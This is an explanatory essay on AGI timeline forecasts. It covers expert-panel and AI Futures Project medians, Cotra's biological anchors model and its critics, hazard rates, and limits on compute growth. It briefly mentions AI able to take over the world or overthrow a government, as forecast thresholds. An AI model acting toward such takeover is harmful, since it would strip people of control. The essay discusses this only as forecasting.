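# Are AGI Forecasts Centred Near 2050 Too Late? The Evidence for Long and Short Timelines

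## What is being dated, and what a median near 2050 says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. It has no standard test, so forecasters have to choose a threshold before they choose a date. The arrival date matters because it determines how long people have to prepare, for example by doing safety research or writing laws. As of late 2026, well-informed forecasters still disagree by more than twenty years about the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

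The median near 2050 comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), who answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question concerned an AI system on commercial sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

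The early date is from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. They define this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Their range includes 50%, so the group's medians cluster around the start of 2028.

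Some of this gap comes from differences in the questions rather than disagreement about AI. The AI Futures group forecasts what happens if nobody deliberately slows things down, a condition its August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), describes as progress "as fast as is technically feasible". The panel's question had no such condition, so a panellist who expects regulation or a war over Taiwan should give a later year. The question also required a product on sale at a tolerable price, and the panel answered it six months earlier. The AI Futures group, however, set a higher bar for skill, requiring the level of top experts rather than the 90th percentile. Prices and possible regulation are unlikely to add up to twenty years, so most of the disagreement is probably real.

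A forecast of 2050 has only recently come to count as late. Toner (2025) recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that, in the years before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued only that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" replied that there was no evidence it would arrive in the next 30. In 2016 one writer wrote 8,500 words to defend a 10% chance by 2036. By 2025, Toner observes, the forecasts of industry leaders and many well-known sceptics ranged from about three to twenty years, so even "long" timelines would have counted as short before ChatGPT.

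A reader raised a fair objection to this in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, replying that long timelines have become short only among people in tech. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that the physicists may not have known the latest models, but added that people in tech may not know how hard the physics is. The 2026 panel's median forecast is still 24 years away, beyond the end of Toner's window, which gives the objection some support.

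### Rival thresholds

Several other terms compete with AGI, and forecasts for one often turn up in arguments about another.

- *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model dated this, with a median of about 2050, and two years later Cotra, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, reported considerably shorter personal timelines.
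- *High-level machine intelligence* is the term in the largest survey of AI researchers. It arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- *Full automation of labour*, from the same survey, arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than a human does it.
- *Full automation of remote work* covers only jobs that a person can do through a computer. One common wording asks for AI able to replace 99% of the jobs that are fully remote today.

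Definitions of AGI vary in strength. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can do *most* economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. The expert panel's definition requires AI to cover *every* non-physical occupation. A forecaster could easily expect AI to meet these two definitions years apart.

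The survey of AI researchers is the clearest example of how much wording can matter. Sarma and colleagues report that its median was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. They explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to consider feasibility and leave adoption aside, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation is left over. So the gap probably tells us more about how people react to the word "labour" than about AI. Even with the definition fixed, changing how the question is put can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, though, because as Sarma and colleagues point out, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very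 different conclusions.

Toner responds by writing "human-level AI" instead of "AGI", on the grounds that an obviously vague phrase prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" The philosopher Toby Ord defends the term "AGI". In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from the valley and plan for it, but once they are in the mist, they can't tell where it began. Ord thinks we have now reached the stage where the boundary is unclear. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing models already count as AGI, and Ord, who would set the bar somewhat higher, accepts that this is now debatable.

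In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, for well over a century the most famous open question about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. That May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% success. Yet the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. His reason, given in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), is that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how productive they can be in a job.

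In a few years, a system with this profile could be superb at mathematics and code but still mediocre at work where the goal keeps shifting and quality is a matter of judgement, or where nobody learns for months whether a decision was right. Would that system count as AGI?

Our system meets the narrowest of the AI Futures thresholds, the "automated coder", which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It fails the expert panel's test if it falls short in even one occupation, for example by handling only 80% of what a good hospital administrator does at a desk. It fails the remote-work test for much the same reason, and it is nowhere near high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. But it might well be transformative by Ord's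 definition, which requires AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A system that does research brilliantly and administration badly could conceivably meet that threshold. The thresholds therefore have no fixed order, and two people who used different ones could make different forecasts and both be right about the same machine in 2032.

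### Reading a timeline distribution

Instead of naming one year, a careful forecaster gives a timeline distribution, which spreads probability over all the years in which AGI might arrive. The *median* is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The *mode* is the single most likely year. The *80% interval* runs from the year by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival to the year by which they give a 90% chance.

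In most published AI forecasts, these are quite far apart. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures group and one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo's distribution for top-expert-dominating AI had its mode in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. This shape, with a hump near the start and a long tail to the right, is called right skew. We should expect it because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed almost without limit.

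Confusion between the mode and the median has already misled readers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and much of the press treated the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

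Survey respondents rarely give a complete probability curve. In the survey of AI researchers, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so the resulting median depends partly on the analysts' choices.

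The *hazard rate* is less familiar and, for this dispute, more useful. It is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Suppose the probability that AGI is still absent falls from S₀ to S₁ over n years. Then the average hazard rate is

h = 1 − (S₁/S₀)^(1/n).

This can be worked out for the expert panel. Besides the median of 2050, Forecasting Research Institute gives the experts' quartiles: 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. All three years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80%, so each quarter of the distribution carries 20% in absolute terms. (This is approximate, because multiplying one median answer by another does not exactly reproduce any expert's view.)

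| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2039 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20% | 2.6% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 20% | 2.7% |
| 2066 to 2099 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 20% | – |

If we include the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, and the median moves to about 2057. The headline figure therefore makes the panel's forecast look slightly bolder than it is. But a median of 2050 doesn't rule out earlier arrival, and the panel gives a one-in-five chance of AGI before 2040, mostly in the 2030s, which is too large to ignore.

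The hazard rates also show how sharply the panel and the AI Futures group disagree about the near term. If the panel's first 20% of probability is spread evenly over time, it implies a less than 3% chance of arrival before 2028. Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% for the same period, though for a different threshold and assuming no slowdown. The two groups' medians are twenty-odd years apart, but their probabilities for the next year or so also differ by a factor of more than ten, which means they disagree about what is happening now.

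Kokotajlo's hazard rates also have a different shape. On Ord's reading, the curve gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, which implies hazard rates of roughly 11%, 15% and 10% a year. This rise and fall makes sense for someone who thinks the present approach will probably work soon, because if it hasn't worked by 2033, something was wrong with the theory and the wait could be long. The panel's hazard rate is low now and higher in the 2040s. To defend that shape, one has to think that AGI needs something still missing that people are more likely to find later than in the next few years.

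### Three complaints about 2050

People who object to forecasts centred near 2050 tend to treat three separate claims as one, but evidence for one claim may not support the others.

One complaint is that *the median is too late*, meaning that the forecaster should reach 50% in an earlier year, such as 2035 or 2028. To establish this, one needs reasons to think that AGI is more likely than not by that earlier date, and these are hard to get from any single trend.

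Another is that *the distribution is too narrow*. Ord gives two reasons. Informed people disagree so widely that a narrow range would leave almost no chance that some of one's peers see more clearly, and many of those people individually hold very broad distributions already. Ord's own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that stretches from 3 years to 100. The argument is good for an outsider with no special insight. It is weaker for someone who has examined the rival cases and found one of them bad, since disagreement is a reason for doubt only if the people who disagree are about equally reliable. In any case, it does little to favour either short or long timelines, because widening a distribution around the same median moves probability into both the 2020s and the 2080s.

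The third is that *the early years get too little probability*. This can be true even if the median is exactly right. The panel's 40% by 2050 could instead consist of 20% before 2030, 10% in the 2030s and 10% from 2040 to 2050. The chance by 2050 would not change, and if the later years stayed as they were, neither would the median. But the chance of AGI before 2030 would rise from about 6% to 20%, and a government that took the new figure seriously would act very differently this year.

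Some forecasters hold roughly this view. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has been known for his long timelines, and Ord cites his median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In late November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026). Yet he also gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years, in which AI improves AI software so fast that progress keeps accelerating without much more hardware. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on far more than their medians suggested.

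Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. That estimate does not determine a median. Someone could accept it and still have a median of 2050 if they believed that the current approach will stall unless it succeeds almost at once, and so spread the next 17 percentage points over the following quarter-century.

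## Forecasts built on computing power: where 2050 came from and what has happened since

The best-known source of the 2050 date is a calculation that Ajeya Cotra made in 2020 while working for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, then worked out when somebody could afford that much. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), which announced the work, warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share just the main graphs. The "biological anchors" report, as it became known, nevertheless became the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

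### From the brain to a date

Cotra asked in which year a project could get enough computation to train a single "transformative model", one whose many running copies would together amount to transformative AI. This is a narrower question than when AGI will arrive. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a step-by-step summary by the research group Epoch AI, points out that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to reach transformative AI. Somebody might find a more efficient way first, so Cotra's answer could serve as a soft upper bound on the date.

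The unit throughout is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them.

Cotra's report starts from a guess that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Because the right comparison with the brain isn't obvious, Cotra made several. One counts the operations a person's brain performs between birth and age 32. That is about a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations, only ten times what training GPT-3 took. Cotra raised the median estimate to about 10²⁸, because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because the raw figure implied a good chance that the largest systems of 2020 were already transformative, which they plainly weren't.

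The estimate at the other extreme treats evolution as one very long search for the human brain and counts all the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, and arrived at 10⁴¹.

Most of the weight went on something in between. Suppose the model has to do roughly as much computation per second of experience as a brain does, and has as many adjustable parameters as neural networks of that size usually have. Published scaling laws then give the number of training examples it needs, and

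training computation = computation per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples.

The middle term, which Cotra calls the *effective horizon length*, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word but might be months for learning to run a company. Cotra considered short horizons (up to about 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about 12 days) and long ones (up to about 32 years), and named horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast. Cotra also included a "genome" anchor, which assumes a long horizon but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

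| Anchor | Median training computation, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Starting from the anchor that needs the least computing power, the cumulative weight reaches 30% at the genome anchor and 60% at the medium-horizon anchor, so the midpoint of the combined distribution falls in the medium-horizon range.

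That settles how much computation the model needs. When somebody can afford it depends on how three things change:

- *Algorithms.* The computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, down to a floor that differs from anchor to anchor.
- *Hardware prices.* The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling a millionfold.
- *Spending.* The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The figure then doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

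Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's reasons for these numbers. Cotra based the spending path on what big technology companies could raise. The richest had more than $100 billion in cash and market values near $1 trillion, so by 2040 one of them might spend hundreds of billions on a project to build a transformative model, perhaps $100 billion of it on the final training run. Cotra based the 1% ceiling on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which cost about 1.7% and 3.6% of one year's GDP, spread over several years.

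Together, these estimates give about an 8% chance that the required computation is affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. These figures imply hazard rates of about 0.8% a year in the 2020s, 2.7% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 1.7% a year for the rest of the century. The rate falls after 2050 because the inputs grow more slowly once spending reaches its ceiling and the easy gains in price and algorithms run out.

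### How much the growth rate matters

A simplified version of the model, for illustration only, shows which numbers do the work. Let the requirement be 10³⁴ operations, close to the midpoint of Cotra's distribution. GPT-3 took 10²³, so the gap is eleven orders of magnitude, and

years to close the gap = 11 ÷ (orders of magnitude gained per year).

Cotra's long-run parameters give a combined gain of roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Spending doubles every two years, which adds 0.15, and computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which adds 0.12. Algorithms add about another 0.12. At the combined rate, the gap closes after about 27 years, in 2047. At one order of magnitude a year, it closes after 11 years, in 2031.

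Errors in the anchors move the forecast date less than one might expect. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than 10³⁴, the date is seven or eight years later at the slow growth rate and three years later at the fast one. Most of the early argument about the report concerned the anchors, which are its strangest part, but an error in the growth rate was a greater risk to the forecast.

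### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI safety, thought the anchors were strange enough to invalidate the forecast. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues this through imagined dialogues, the first with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain does 10¹³ operations a second, projected that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and concluded that strong AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

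Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on the hardware available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware AGI would take at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. We know almost nothing about the third, and the brain doesn't help us estimate it, because brains and AI systems use computation in such different ways. He parodies the comparison with a prediction that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, which is roughly what the brain runs on. We can tell this is silly because we know something about how brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks comparing the number of operations they perform would look just as silly if we knew as much about how they use computation.

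He also thinks the error makes the estimate of required computation too high. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and brains compensate by running enormous numbers of them in parallel. A fast serial processor can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true, so a skilled builder should need fewer operations than a brain does. More importantly, in thirty years of intensive research somebody will find a method that needs less computation than the best one known in 2020, even if nobody in 2020 can name it. Cotra's model has a parameter for better algorithms, but it steadily reduces the computation needed for the same approach, whereas Yudkowsky expected researchers to switch to a different one. And because nobody knew what value the parameter should have, he suspected that it had ended up at whatever value gave a comfortable answer of thirty years.

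Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote the main reply, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021). He argues that most of the critique is aimed at assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make about how people will build transformative AI and how closely anyone's overall timelines should follow the model. This defence is fair but limited. Cotra never claimed that AGI would come from scaling up a 2020 network. She thought the model was probably too aggressive about the early years, because of regulation and other unforeseen obstacles, and too conservative about the later ones, because researchers would have found other paths by then.

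But this defence implies that the median should fall some way before 2050. If the brute-force route becomes affordable in 2050, and cheaper routes will probably turn up first, then 2050 is a sort of upper bound. Keeping 2050 as the median means assuming that unforeseen obstacles will cancel out unforeseen shortcuts. They might, but nothing in the anchors supports this, and Yudkowsky's point that knowledge accumulates is a decent reason to doubt it.

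### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was that Cotra lowered the bar for what a transformative model must do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If people would otherwise need ten more years to work out how to build an AI scientist, they would need only one year once they had AI systems that sped up AI research tenfold. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, and Cotra thought AI research particularly suited to models trained on short horizons. She had previously leaned towards longer horizons because she expected that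 a transformative model would need to learn hard new skills quickly, as people do. She now thought this ability could come later, after less flexible coding models had sped up the research.

Some more mundane corrections concerned the price of computing. The 2020 estimate used a chip that was already being replaced, and its successor did two to three times as much computation per dollar. Big companies also paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and they were running chips at about half of their theoretical speed, up from a third. Together, these corrections multiply the computation per dollar by 6 to 14, or about one order of magnitude. At the growth rates in the report, an increase of that size would take two or three years.

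Cotra did not speed up the forecast for algorithms. A reader of the update had heard that more recent data pointed to algorithmic efficiency doubling every year, and asked whether she was still assuming a doubling every 2.5 years.

### Which number was wrong

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who had reviewed the report at length in 2022, mostly praised it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra had expected more computing power to improve AI when many people doubted it would, and she had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast hardware would get cheaper. Alexander thinks the forecast went wrong mainly because it underestimated progress in algorithms. Cotra's parameter amounts to an efficiency gain of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later data put the real figure at about 200%, so the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor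 of three every year.

Alexander's figures come from John Crox's 2025 report card on the model Tom Davidson published in 2023 as a successor to Cotra's. Davidson's model added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, and this alone moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold, with 3.6-fold from computation and threefold from algorithms. When Crox put these numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast for AGI became 2030.

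We can check this against the simplified model, again with a gap of eleven orders of magnitude from 2020.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's long-run parameters) | 0.4 | 2047 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for what Cotra and Davidson expected) | 0.56 | 2040 |
| 8.3-fold (the same, with only algorithms corrected) | 0.92 | 2032 |
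| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's figures) | 1.03 | 2031 |

The 3.6-fold figure is higher than the one Cotra's long-run parameters give, presumably because she expected spending to rise much faster before 2025 than after it. Whatever the reason, correcting the algorithm parameter alone moves the forecast most of the way to 2031, so the arithmetic supports Alexander's diagnosis.

Cotra's estimate was far off, and she had written that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main component. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less computation, which is a halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly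 for a narrow, well-defined benchmark, so progress on something as broad as a transformative model should be slower. According to Alexander, later research suggested that it should instead be faster, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by then and advancing the frontier is a hard one. Measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and it is slowest on easy tasks, where the easiest improvements have already been made.

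Two errors caused the shortfall. On a logarithmic scale, the 16-month figure in the data accounts for about 70% of it, and Cotra's decision to adjust that figure to a slower rate accounts for the other 30%.

Correcting the forecast means changing more than one parameter, though, because Cotra also limited how far algorithms could ever improve on those of 2020. For the medium-horizon anchor, the limit was about three orders of magnitude. At a threefold gain every year, algorithms reach it in a little over six years, which is about now. If the limit is real, the remaining eight orders of magnitude have to come from computation alone, and the gap closes in 2034 even if computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. If that growth slows to 2.5-fold from 2027, the gap closes in 2037. A forecast of 2030 or 2031 therefore depends on algorithms continuing to improve at full speed past the point where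 Cotra thought they would stop. She may well have been wrong about the limit too.

Several people noticed this weakness early. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs. He was mainly worried about Moore's law (the long-running trend towards cheaper computing), but he mentioned almost in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also objected that the model used fixed numbers for such inputs instead of ranges.

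A February 2022 critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, makes the same complaint about fixed numbers but reaches the opposite conclusion. The critic expected hardware prices to halve every three to four years at best, more slowly than Cotra assumed, and concluded that the true distribution was both wider and later. Someone replied that a wider distribution has a thicker tail on the left as well as the right, so admitting more uncertainty should *raise* the chance of transformative AI by 2030. In hindsight, this may be the most useful remark in the debate, because the original model put less than 10% probability on dates as early as those many forecasters now treat as central, partly because it included no uncertainty about how fast algorithms would improve.

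### Was the method at fault?

Alexander's critics think he was too lenient on the method. A rejoinder on the forum LessWrong the same month argued that if a procedure yields a figure based mostly on nematodes, nobody should trust its other figures. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that dropping all but the most plausible one barely changes the answer. The rejoinder replied that averaging helps when several sound methods each have a bit of noise, but not when the methods have little to do with the subject.

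The same author disputed Alexander's claim that the paradigm has not changed since 2020. Yudkowsky had predicted that researchers would find a different way to use computation, and around 2024 they began building "reasoning" models, which do much more computation before giving an answer. Progress sped up even though GPT-5's training run was at most about ten times larger than GPT-4's, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more computation than the last. Alexander regards this as a kink in the curve, probably too small to show on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Others in the discussion added that the amount of extra computation a model can usefully do when answering is limited, because it soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person. Yudkowsky's prediction seems partly right, because the new technique did change where the computation goes, but the labs achieved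 this by training much the same kind of network in a new way.

A different worry, raised in the comments at Astral Codex Ten, is that Cotra may have settled on a date that would not sound too outlandish. One reader noticed that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened the timeline, and that none was a straightforward increase in the algorithm parameter. This doesn't prove social pressure, as the reader admitted, but it does show how many of the forecast's assumptions could be adjusted.

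Other people put different numbers into Cotra's model and got very different dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into the model while leaving the anchors unchanged. The superforecasters expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years, which moved the median to about 2090, even though they were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, if only for image classifiers. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which new estimates had exceeded by 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to the one he believed and getting a median of around 2030.

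Yudkowsky argues that if the same anchors can give 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills in the numbers, forecasters should admit that their intuition comes first. Kokotajlo replies that the reverse was true for him, because working through the model changed his mind. He regards his later forecasts as building directly on Cotra's.

More recently Yudkowsky has criticised Open Philanthropy itself. He argues that sponsoring and citing the report reflects badly on the foundation more than on Cotra, because the foundation had an explanation of the error in 2021 and, as far as he could tell, ignored it. He would not have minded if it had labelled the report as obviously wrong but perhaps worth building on. The report's defenders reply that it never claimed much confidence, that many people around the foundation had expected even later dates and revised their estimates in the right direction because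 of it, and that Cotra moved her median ten years earlier within two years.

Cotra's announcement said that the report's conclusions did not yet reflect an institutional view at Open Philanthropy. But Karnofsky described the method as the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his own thinking about timelines, and in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the forecast he found most informative. So Yudkowsky is right that the report had real influence on the organisation's leadership. It is harder to say whether a better forecast was available. *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, mentions that Yudkowsky gave few numbers of his own, apart from a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030. A critic who correctly says that a forecast is too late deserves credit, but a foundation can't easily plan a budget without a more specific estimate.

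The case for "one bad parameter" also has a weakness that neither side has made much of. AGI has not arrived, so the 2030 date that Alexander reports from the corrected model can't yet be checked. His evidence for it is that it "matches the current vibes", but opinions differ, and the expert panel that answered a few months later had a median of 2050. Since 2020, the claim that effective compute drives progress has held up well, but the forecast of how fast effective compute would grow has done badly. The claim that a transformative model needs something like 10³⁴ operations has had almost no test. If effective compute has grown by about one order of magnitude a year since GPT-3, it is now near 10²⁹. That is past the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5%, and still well short of all the others.

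Forecasters who kept the framework have mostly dropped its biological comparisons. The AI Futures Project still measures progress in effective compute, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes setting the requirement from measured time horizons, the length of software task that models can complete. This answers Yudkowsky's main complaint, since it relies on what AI systems do with computation rather than on the brain. The difficulty then becomes deciding how long a task a system must be able to complete before it counts as an automated coder.

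### Why growth may slow around 2030

The inputs are still growing quickly, but growth in one of the main ones has slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The largest training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only temporarily, by taking a bigger share of it.

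Money may be the first limit on the growth of training computation. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year and hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, the cost of the largest run must rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from the $1 billion that Cotra projected for 2025, it would reach 1% of American GDP, around $300 billion, at about the end of 2030. This estimate is rough, since longer training runs could supply some of the growth and the 1% ceiling is only a guess based on Apollo and the Manhattan Project. But spending can't grow much faster than the economy indefinitely.

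Power demand follows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres lists the largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at an estimated 946 megawatts. If the largest site grows in step with the chip supply, and chips do twice as much work per watt every two years, it would need more than 9 gigawatts by 2030, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. That is conceivable. Another four years at the same pace would take it to nearly 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity use today.

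The limit on chips themselves is further off. A chip-industry insider, replying to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, wrote that the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. At those rates a single factory would cost all of world output by about 2080, so the growth in cost has to slow well before then. Another reader objected that more expensive factories also make more chips, which has kept the cost per chip steady. The insider answered that this works only until the world can no longer afford one whole factory, because nobody can build a fraction of one. In 2021 the Dutch company ASML sold 42 of the most advanced chip-printing machines, at about €150 million each, and nobody knows how to make a smaller version.

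Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also forecasts that growth in computing power will start to slow around 2029.

A slowdown would matter because, in this kind of model, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how much effective compute grows that year. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the next ten orders of magnitude has an 8% chance of being the one that produces AGI, and the remaining 20% covers everything beyond them. Effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until the end of 2030. After that, it either continues at the same rate or slows to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, which is about what Cotra's price and algorithm parameters give once spending stops growing.

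| | No slowdown | Slowdown after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 32% | 32% |
| Hazard rate in 2030 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Hazard rate in 2031 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Median | early 2033 | late 2039 |

The slowdown does not change the probability of AGI in the early years, but it delays the median by almost seven years and leaves about a quarter of the probability after 2050. The delay is longer for someone who is more sceptical about each step. At 5% per order of magnitude, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 20%, and the median is 2036 without a slowdown and 2054 with one. A forecaster could therefore reasonably keep a median in the 2050s and still have to give AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving within about four years.

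Cotra made a version of this argument in 2022. Several readers had objected that her new probabilities implied a hazard rate that fell far too steeply, from about 6% a year in the late 2030s to only about 2% in the 2040s. She answered that the spending boom was unsustainable unless it led to transformative AI, so the probability gained each year would shrink once companies could no longer keep multiplying their budgets. She then expected this to happen in the 2040s or 2050s, when a training run would cost tens of billions of dollars, but faster growth has since brought the date closer.

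The argument is weaker if AI earns enough for companies to spend far more than 1% of GDP on it, or if AI systems can improve AI software without much new hardware, in which case a chip shortage may hardly matter. On the other hand, researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a slowdown in chips would probably slow progress in algorithms too. The readers who challenged Cotra also had a point about timing. Nobody knows which year growth will slow, and a forecaster who spreads the slowdown over, say, 2028 to 2036 gets a hazard rate that falls gradually over most of a decade instead of dropping sharply at the end of 2030.

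## What surveys and forecasting panels say now

Critics could find the mistake in Cotra's forecast because she had published the numbers behind it. They can't check most AGI forecasts this way, because those come from asking a group of people for a year, and each person answers from their own unstated assumptions. The two most quoted dates near mid-century, 2047 and 2050, both come from forecasts of this kind.

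### Published AI researchers

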